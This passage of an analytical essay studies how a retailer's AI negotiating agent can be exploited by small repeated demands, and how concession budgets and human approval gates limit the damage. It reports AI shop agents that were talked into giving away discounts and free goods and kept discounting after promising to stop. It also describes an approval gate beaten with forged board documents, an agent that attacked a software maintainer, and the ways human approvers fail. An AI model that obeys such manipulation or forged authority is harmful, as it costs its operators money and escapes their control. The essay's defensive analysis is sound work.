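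The agent's comparison is right only for a single demand. Asking about each demand separately would cost even more than conceding every time, since 500 requests at 50 each come to 25,000. The retailer saves money only if the agent asks about the whole pattern. If the manager's first answer covers all the later demands, the retailer pays 50 instead of 20,000. So the agent should ask as soon as it expects even one more demand of the same kind, because two concessions cost 80.

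The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a child must have invented such "salami tactics". In his example, a child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth a quarrel.

A concession budget limits how much the agent can concede before it must refuse or ask the manager. If the cap is 1,000 a day, the carrier can exhaust it in a little over an hour with 25 demands of 40. The manager, if asked about the next demand, will see 25 identical ones from the same company.

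If the cap resets at midnight, the carrier can take 1,000 just before and another 1,000 just after, so the cap should apply to any 24-hour period. If each account has its own cap, a carrier with 20 accounts can take 20,000 again. But if all partners share one cap, a greedy partner can leave nothing for one with a real emergency. The retailer probably needs two limits, for example 200 for each company and 1,000 overall.

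A patient carrier can also take exactly what the budget allows every day. The table shows how much it would collect in 30 days under different limits, excluding the cost of asking the manager.

| Limit on the agent | Conceded in 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 600,000 |
| 1,000 a day | 30,000 |
| 1,000 on the first day, then half the previous day's budget for as long as the demands continue | 1,880 |
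| One concession, then none until the carrier gives something back | 40 |

The stricter limits also affect honest partners. A carrier whose servers fail for a week may need 25 favours a day, but under the third rule it would get three on the fourth day. Only the manager could grant more.

A budget also depends on the agent valuing its concessions correctly. If it values each one at 4 when the actual loss is 40, it can make 250 of them and lose 10,000 while counting only 1,000 against its limit.

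### False alarms and attacks at night

A company may leave pauses out of the budget because they seem harmless. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Similarly, if certain error messages make the retailer's agent hold its queries for ten minutes, an opponent could stop it completely by sending six fake ones an hour.

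The retailer can deduct the value of the orders lost during each pause from the budget. If each pause loses 100 in orders, the agent could pause ten times a day before it had to ask. The agent could also require better evidence after several false alarms, but an opponent might then set off false alarms to make it less cautious before doing real damage. So several false alarms in a row are a good reason to call a human, even if each pause was cheap.

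Staying still can also harm people who have no part in the dispute. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes how two vandals attacked a Waymo robotaxi with a passenger inside late one night in May, shattering the windscreen. The car stayed where it was for about ten minutes, and the passenger could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move it. Driving away would have been a much safer way to de-escalate, but the asymmetric approval rule doesn't specify whether an agent should pause or withdraw.

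An opponent that attacks at night benefits from the longer response delay and may also collect concessions. Suppose the retailer's agent tries to placate the carrier by conceding 40 every ten minutes until the manager wakes up. Over eight hours, it would give away 1,920 in 48 concessions. The daily budget would stop it after about four hours, and it would then have to refuse, defend itself and wait. A smaller budget at night makes sense because nobody is monitoring the total.

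### The advantage of being unable to concede

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede. One of his examples is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer and $16,000 to the seller, so any price in between benefits both. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller learns about the bet, she can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

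This works only if the seller knows about the bet, believes it, and hasn't already committed herself. Suppose the retailer and the carrier are dividing 300 spare queries a second. If the carrier's agent can't accept fewer than 250 and the retailer's agent may accept anything, the retailer will probably get 50. If the retailer had first forbidden its agent to accept fewer than 150, and the carrier knew it, the carrier would have had to settle for 150. But if each company sets its limit without knowing about the other's, the limits add up to 400, more than the 300 available, and the agents can't make a deal until a human relaxes one of the limits.

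Businesses often apply Schelling's argument by requiring approval for concessions, which the asymmetric approval rule lets an agent make alone. A car salesman can refuse a lower price on his own but needs his manager's approval for a discount, and he usually makes sure the customer knows it. Like an agent under the rule, he has no authority to threaten the customer on his own.

Theory supports the employer. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyses a seller who hires an intermediary to negotiate with a buyer. If their contract can commit the seller, she gains substantially by setting a minimum price and paying the intermediary a commission only above it. If it can't, the best contract pays the intermediary a fixed share of the price.

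A limit is worth much less if the other side can't check it. *Lying about Delegation* studies this with a version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The proposer could let a third person choose the offer, or choose it himself and claim that the third person had. Responders couldn't check, and some proposers lied. Customers have similar reasons to doubt a salesman who says his manager set the limit. An AI agent's limit might be more convincing if a neutral party, such as the address service, enforced it.

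Experiments suggest that delegating also affects bargaining in ways Schelling's argument doesn't cover. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers in the ultimatum game got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. The delegate didn't commit the proposer to anything, so commitment can't explain the gain. When responders used delegates without the proposers observing it, the responders' share fell, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer.

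This last result is a bad sign for the retailer. Like a responder, its agent can refuse any offer without approval, but this won't improve the carrier's offers if the carrier expects the agent to give in.

Tighter limits on concessions have a drawback, though, because bargaining through agents already wastes some of the possible gains. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found that it was substantially less efficient than direct bargaining between the people the agents represented. They think this explains why bargaining often breaks down in the real world but works so well face to face in the laboratory. According to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, the dominant view is that lawyers prolong and escalate disputes in ways that enrich the profession but not its clients. An AI agent has no fees to earn from a long dispute, so it may waste less.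 Still, a retailer should expect to lose some deals if it requires human approval for every concession, and to get worse terms if it requires approval for none.

### Are automatic threats more credible?

The asymmetric approval rule also rules out the opposite commitment, in which an agent is certain to retaliate. Schelling's best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

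Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether the same logic strengthens nuclear threats. They surveyed two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and 117 members of parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. The first version of the warning was vague. In two later versions, President Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike on Britain and other European countries. In one, humans kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch as soon as it detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one explicit version, while the MPs read both.

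Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first public sample, 35% thought a nuclear strike was likely if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56% thought so if it defied an explicit one. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Automating the threat had a less consistent effect.

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
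|---|---|---|---|
| Does a strike seem more likely if NATO defies the threat? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Are people less willing to defy it? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Does an accidental strike seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The second sample read a milder text that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. The MPs' answers are the most puzzling because, on average, they put the chance of a strike at about 39% whoever controlled the launch, yet they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a new technology that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down.

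The threats also caused a backlash. Members of the public who read an explicit threat saw Russia as more dangerous, were more willing to raise defence spending significantly, and were less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation didn't clearly add to the backlash, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinions close to the limit. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated launch systems, which they warn could make nuclear use more likely.

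These results are less of a problem for the asymmetric approval rule than Schelling's argument suggests. Most of the gain came from stating the threat clearly, which a manager can approve without handing the decision to a machine. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the launch system was on. Real opponents rarely get such confirmation, and the Soviet Union kept Dead Hand secret. The retailer would have to prove to the carrier that its agent would retaliate automatically, and the agent would then retaliate even if the overload was a software fault.

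### Cars that always give way

Driverless cars are probably the best-known machines that reliably yield. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes crossing the road as a game of chicken in which pedestrians usually yield. They do so even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and a collision would hurt them far more than the driver.

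Suppose a pedestrian would lose ten seconds by waiting, and considers being hit as bad as losing ten million seconds, or nearly four months. She should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. She therefore waits when the driver is an unknown human, but she can cross whenever the car has room to stop if she knows that it always will. Millard-Ball predicted that driverless cars would therefore be slow in dense city centres, and that some people would walk or cycle instead. He noted that planners could fence off the road and punish jaywalkers, or give the streets to pedestrians. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares being a passenger to driving among unaccompanied five-year-olds.

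Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this kind of exploitation in an online game. A participant and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite sides 20 times, and the car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the computer's car always backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge out of turn. In the other group, it also backed off, but punished the participant in the next round by crawling across the bridge and blocking the way for 18 seconds, which cut the participant's pay for that round to 2 cents at most.

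About 15% of the participants in each group never took the bridge out of turn. In the control group, all 16 of the others did it more than once. In the group that faced retaliation, 14 of the 31 who took it out of turn stopped after one attempt. Several control participants admitted to knowingly exploiting the car, and only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the group that faced retaliation.

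An agent under the asymmetric approval rule would need a human's approval to retaliate like this, because the retaliating car took the bridge even when the participant had the right of way, which left him worse off than he was entitled to be. The experiment didn't include a car that refused to back off when it had the right of way but never retaliated. The retailer needs that comparison because its agent may refuse but not retaliate.

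Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, come closer to testing refusal. When their small research vehicle was on course to meet a pedestrian, it repeatedly chose at random between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as the two got closer, but there was always some chance that it wouldn't. In trials with 27 people who each crossed its path 20 times, the pedestrian went first in 57% of these conflicts and the vehicle in 43%.

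The trial shows that a vehicle can negotiate for space in this way, but not that people were afraid of it. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and a person on board could stop it. The pedestrians behaved as though a collision would be no worse than losing three seconds, and in three cases they deliberately tested the emergency stop. The trial also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded.

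Waymo has changed its real cars in the same direction. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the cars used to wait politely at stop signs and let others in. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. In Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, another Waymo manager says he had expected a trade-off between obeying traffic law and getting passengers there in reasonable time, but there wasn't one, because an assertive driver is more predictable.

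Refusing to yield when it's your turn isn't a threat, and Waymo's cars can apparently do it and still be very safe. The company reports that they have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, though it is an interested party, and Bindley also describes an illegal U-turn and a car that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its bonnet.

More assertive driving hasn't stopped Waymo's cars from getting stuck. Barmann reports that on 4 July 2026, immobilised Waymos blocked key streets in San Francisco after the fireworks, and the mayor asked the state for new rules. In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in one of them, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Whatever the cause, a machine that yields less often has to be better at recognising the people it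 must obey.

### Tungsten cubes and a free PlayStation

Claude has shown that an agent can give away a lot when people simply ask. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked it into giving them numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. Claude also offered employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

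Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop. Anthropic added a second AI agent as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the whole price rather than part of it. A concession budget that counted only discounts would have missed these increases, so the retailer should measure every kind of concession in the same unit.

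The shop began to make money, but Anthropic doubts that the chief executive deserves the credit. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Better instructions helped more, as did requiring the shopkeeper to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

In late 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters took only days to get nearly all the stock for free from a vending machine run by an AI agent. It included a PlayStation 5 that they had persuaded the agent to buy for "marketing purposes", as one of them writes in To Vima. According to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), another reporter told the agent that it was breaking an obviously fake company rule and must stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. An opponent could stage the same kind of false alarm.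 A reporter also attacked the approval gate, using forged board documents that suspended the chief executive's authority to approve anything. The retailer's agent should therefore accept changes to its limits only through a channel that its opponents can't write to.

These models are now more than a year old, the testers were trying to break them, and giving a customer a discount isn't quite the same as calming a dispute. Yet Claude Sonnet 4, which ran the shop for part of the second phase, also played in Payne's simulated nuclear crises and never chose a concession there. Because the same model can give in easily in one setting and refuse to in another, a company has to test its agent in the kind of dispute it will face, against people who know what it is allowed to give away.

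### Making exploitation unprofitable

Requiring something in return is the strictest limit in the table of small demands, but an opponent can fake a concession. The carrier could raise its traffic from 500 queries a second to 900, cut it to 700, and ask for something in return for the cut. The agent should measure both sides' concessions from what each company is entitled to. The carrier is entitled to 500, so at 700 it is still taking 200 too many and has conceded nothing. The two sides' concessions also have to be of similar value, or the carrier will trade concessions worth 1 for concessions worth 40.

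Making concessions reversible limits how long each one lasts but not how many the agent makes. If the carrier can get a concession renewed every evening, the retailer might as well have granted it permanently. Reversing a concession early is also an escalation, because it takes away something the carrier now has a right to. An agent that has promised 600 queries until Friday would therefore need approval to withdraw them on Wednesday. It can let a short concession expire without approval, because the carrier was promised nothing beyond that point.

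A human audit the next morning can catch what the agent missed, but only after a first-day loss of 20,000 without a budget or 1,000 with one. Checking concessions individually is a poor way to audit them. Suppose 25 of the day's 500 concessions belong to a scheme. If the manager examines 60 at random, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 25, but she may well not recognise it, because a single concession of 40 looks reasonable. Adding up the concessions by company would show her the pattern immediately. She also needs the power to cut the carrier's budget to zero or bill it for the excess.

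The most reliable defences make exploitation unprofitable without harming anyone. Strategists distinguish threats of punishment from threats of denial, in which a country warns that an attack will fail. An agent can often use denial without making a threat. If the retailer's agent considers requests for favours only once an hour, the carrier can win at most 24 a day, worth 960, and never exhausts the budget. But a partner with an urgent problem would have to wait up to an hour or phone the manager.

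Another defence is to make demands costly. Suppose the retailer requires a written reason and supporting logs with every demand, which cost the carrier 10 to prepare. A successful demand still brings in 40, so demands become unprofitable once the agent grants fewer than one in four. This uses the same idea as Soni and Fox's vehicle but replaces the small chance of a collision with a large chance of a refusal. The defence is weaker if the carrier's software can fabricate convincing logs for almost nothing.

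Denial also burdens people who did nothing wrong. The fences that Millard-Ball describes would keep traffic moving but would send every pedestrian on a detour, and paperwork for each request slows down honest partners as well as greedy ones. Denial also fails when the opponent's leverage is beyond the retailer's control. If the carrier threatens to stop collecting parcels a week before Christmas unless it permanently gets 700 queries a second, no filter or waiting period will help. A concession budget can only stop the agent from conceding immediately, and the manager then has to decide how to respond.

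## Do human approvers restrain escalation?

When the concession budget runs out and the carrier is still pressing, the retailer's manager has to decide whether to fight back. The asymmetric approval rule depends on her refusing when fighting back would be a mistake. In the worked example of human review, she stops 24 of 30 mistaken requests, but that figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real one for disputes between AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from war games, experiments with machine advice, and data on how people answer approval requests.

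### Experts in a Taiwan crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of national security experts and language models in the same war game. The final version covers 214 experts in 48 teams. An earlier version, published in conference proceedings, covers 107 experts in 21 teams.

In the game, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president, whose priorities are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. On the first move, the team recommends when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, a misfire has caused Chinese casualties, and the team must respond to China's reaction.

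The experts were not consistently milder than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the first move, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets. Lamparth and colleagues scored each response by subtracting its de-escalatory actions from its aggressive ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the experts' level of aggression when they simulated a team discussion before deciding. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its simulated discussions grew longer.

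The experts did better at staying calm once they had started calmly.

| Players | Chance of aggression on move two after an aggressive move one | The same, after a de-escalatory move one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Even so, teams of experts that had begun by de-escalating turned aggressive 65% of the time after their own side's weapon caused an accident. The margin of error runs from 50% to 78%, so the experts may not have differed from GPT-4.

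Another result casts more doubt on an approval gate. Describing the AI weapon as accurate or inaccurate in the briefings had no detectable effect on what the experts recommended, and neither did the crew's level of training. With only about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But if approvers give the same answer however reliable an agent is, they can't be doing much to catch its mistakes.

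Nobody in this game reviewed a request from an AI system, and all three models are now old. We can learn more from the game about the experts, who were probably better prepared for a crisis than most managers would be.

### When the opponent's AI is a mystery

*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS scripted Purple State to escalate in each of the three rounds, whatever the players did.

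CSIS randomly split the players into two groups. One knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and intelligence services, and the other knew only that Purple had such AI systems. Their briefings were otherwise identical.

In the first round, both groups mixed diplomacy with economic, military and other measures. The overall pressure they applied did not differ significantly, but they seemed to signal differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest signals ten times. The other group chose them four times and preferred mid-level moves that would test how Purple reacted.

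By the third round Purple had struck Green's own airfields, ports and satellites. Players who knew about Purple's AI replied with limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who didn't know struck harder, and some argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, so the players who struck harder weren't knowingly taking a greater risk.

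This third-round difference was the only statistically significant one among about six comparisons. Even if AI made no difference, six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time at the usual 5% threshold. CSIS wants more players, including more from outside the United States. If the result is real, a manager who knows nothing about the carrier's agent may approve a flood partly to see how the agent responds. Telling her how that agent has behaved in past disputes might make her more patient.

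### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice instead of checking it. A person may follow bad advice, or may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The manager could approve a flood because her agent puts the probability of an attack at 95%, or she could assume that any message the classifier lets through is harmless.

In their 2024 paper *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most likely to rely too much on automation. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

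People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the experiment compared different people instead of following anyone as they learned. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a half-day course on AI would make the manager a better approver, because a little knowledge might just make her more likely to trust the agent.

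Refusing every request would also fail, because it would block the sound ones and amount to a ban on escalation. The approver needs to know when the agent tends to be wrong, which requires feedback on how its earlier requests turned out.

### Approving by habit

Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from repetition. A person who answers many similar requests, nearly all of them harmless, gradually stops reading them. She may click "approve" to get back to her work even if she doesn't trust the machine at all.

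Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most requests to edit a file or run a test are fine, so whether those users were careless depends on how many of the requests were bad. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 requests were mistaken, and the manager approved 69 in total. If she had approved 93, she could have stopped at most seven of the 30 mistaken requests.

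Anthropic also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems. That can work well for code, which a programmer can often restore, but it works badly for a threat, because the carrier will have read it by the time the manager interrupts.

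Rare problems are also hard to spot. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images of cluttered luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. False alarms from a classifier therefore fill the manager's queue and make her worse at recognising the real cases in it.

Airports counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray feed. The retailer could similarly plant some obviously bad requests, set up so that approving one has no effect. If the manager approves eight of 20, the company learns that she misses about 40% of even the obvious ones, which it couldn't tell from her overall approval rate. The planted requests also make bad ones less rare, which should help her stay alert.

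### The dispute over machine speed

The debate over whether people can keep up with machines is most heated in the military. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for a US House of Representatives hearing on 16 September, lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions.

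One of the witnesses came from Human Rights Watch, whose *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules to address the dangers. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias is strongest in the conditions where militaries most need autonomy.

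No current Pentagon official was on the witness list, but the department had made its case to another House panel in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said the department's AI tools amplify human judgment and had cut the time to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it.

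Software can prepare targets faster without leaving a commander less time to check each one, as long as the number of targets doesn't rise. Suppose he spends five hours a day approving targets, and his staff can prepare ten a day. He has 30 minutes for each. If software prepares the same ten, he still has 30 minutes for each, and his staff have time to help him check. If it prepares 100, he has three minutes for each and can do little except accept what the software proposes, even though it officially only supports his decisions. A limit on how many strikes anyone may approve in a day could therefore matter more than a requirement that someone approve each one.

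The retailer has the same choice. Reviewing all 585 requests from the earlier classifier example in one eight-hour day would give the manager 49 seconds for each. Responsible Statecraft cites a +972 Magazine report that approvals in one AI-assisted military campaign amounted to a few seconds of rubber-stamping.

More time doesn't help if the approver has no way to find the error. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that people who double-check a model's work can't be expected to catch every mistake.

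Critics most often cite a strike on an Iranian girls' school early in the 2026 war. It killed more than 170 civilians, most of them students, according to local authorities quoted in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a preliminary military assessment, which found that American intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. The school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error, not the new technology.

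Both explanations can be true. People failed to update the map, the software used it, and whoever approved the strike apparently didn't have, or didn't consult, anything that contradicted it. *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that three House members introduced a bill in July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The idea is sensible, but the outdated map was itself a non-AI source, so a commander who checked the target against it would have complied with such a rule and still hit the school. The second source must be able to reveal the particular mistake, such as a recent photograph of children in the yard.

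Outsiders also can't tell how often the American military follows its own policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* notes Central Command's position that humans make the final decisions. But Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress doesn't see enough detail to know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes.

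### What a second approver adds

Requiring two people to approve a request, as in the two-person procedure for launching a missile, can reduce the number of bad requests that get through. If each approver misses 20% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 20% × 20% = 4%.

But approvers often make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose that half the time they in effect share one judgement, for example because both read the same AI-written brief. They both miss 20% in those cases and 4% in the rest. The average is 12%, which removes half the benefit of a second approver.

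A second approver also blocks more sound requests. The manager in the earlier example wrongly blocked 7 of 70, or 10%. If two approvers must both agree, and each independently blocks 10% of sound requests, 19% of sound requests fail. The table applies two-person approval to the same 100 requests. It assumes that both people review at the same time, so the second review adds no delay, and it leaves out the value of their time. S is again the harm from a false alarm, and L is the harm from an ignored attack.

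| | One approver | Two, independent | Two who share a judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken requests approved | 6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Sound requests blocked | 7 | 13.3 | about 10.2 |
| Total loss, S = 90 and L = 10 | 736 | 354 | 545 |
| Total loss, S = 50 and L = 50 | 776 | 838 | 807 |
| Total loss, S = 10 and L = 90 | 816 | 1,322 | 1,069 |

The second approver is very valuable in the first case and harmful in the other two. If S and L add up to 100, a second approver benefits the retailer only when S is above about 56. The retailer should therefore require one only for moves that would do serious damage if mistaken, such as ending the whole contract, and let one person decide whether to send a stern warning.

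Making approvers more independent is harder than adding another one. Two approvers will make the same judgement more often if the second can see that the first has approved, or if both come from the same team and dislike the carrier. Another copy of the same AI model may be even less independent. When Lamparth and colleagues had AI models simulate teams, the members rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised discussing the options. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices.

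Agreement between sources can mislead a single approver in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He approved the shot, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners were probably looking at the same movement, in which case the second report added little to the first. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he still wants a human to make the decision.

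### Petrov and the Vincennes

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported it as a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had in fact triggered the satellite warning.

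On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. Seven minutes after the airliner took off, he approved the attack, which killed all 290 people on board.

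People usually cite Petrov's correction of a machine's error in 1983 as proof that a human should have the final word. The Vincennes is an equally good argument for the opposite, because in 1988 its crew misread accurate data from the ship's computers. Automation bias doesn't explain their mistake, since they would have done better to believe the screen.

Neither case can show how often approvers stop a mistaken attack, because both are famous for how they ended and nobody has a full list of the alarms that officers correctly dismissed or wrongly believed. A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was reliable. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. He also had no authority to launch anything, so others could have disregarded his report or reached the same conclusion without him.

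Single cases are more useful for learning what information a particular approver had and what conditions he faced. Petrov had radar data from a source other than the satellites, and his own reason to doubt the satellites. Rogers was in a gun battle and was given a spoken summary that contradicted his own ship's records. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and concluded that it wasn't a threat. He could have been a good second approver, but Rogers didn't need his consent.

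### What to put in front of the manager

The retailer can put its manager in a position closer to Petrov's than to Rogers's. Her screen should show the exact action the agent proposes, including its target, size and end time. The carrier's traffic data should come straight from the address service. She should also have at least one piece of evidence that the agent neither wrote nor selected, which for serious actions could be a phone call to the carrier.

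The order in which she sees the information matters too. If she reads "95% likely to be an attack" first, she may interpret everything else to fit. For serious moves, she could choose between "attack", "fault" and "can't tell" before the screen shows the agent's view. Colorado's new rules on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, reflect a similar worry. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that if a recruiter sees an AI system's score for a job applicant before or while deciding, the state will presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had and whether the recruiter had the authority to disagree.

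The UK Parliament's human rights committee took a similar view in September 2026. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an opinion that the system's output hasn't shaped. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers must also have permission and practical power to act on that opinion in the time available. For example, a manager who needs 20 minutes to investigate lacks that power if the request times out after two.

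One named person should answer for each decision, as Ramos did when he told his commander at once that the shot had been his responsibility. But an approver will approve too much if her boss complains only when she refuses a sound request, and she will refuse nearly everything if he complains only about approved mistakes. He should review a sample of both approvals and refusals, and judge them on what she could have known at the time. The armed forces didn't set a good example when they reprimanded Petrov for his paperwork and gave Rogers a medal for his service as the ship's captain.

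None of this helps if the manager wants to escalate. The approval gate restrains the agent, but she can approve every request, tell the agent to propose harsher moves or publish the late-delivery figures herself. The agent may even be more cautious than she is, as Lamparth and colleagues' models were more cautious than humans about firing first. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, did little to restrain it. To restrain the manager, the company needs limits she can't change and a second approver who doesn't report to her, such as a lawyer who would have to defend the decision if the carrier sued.
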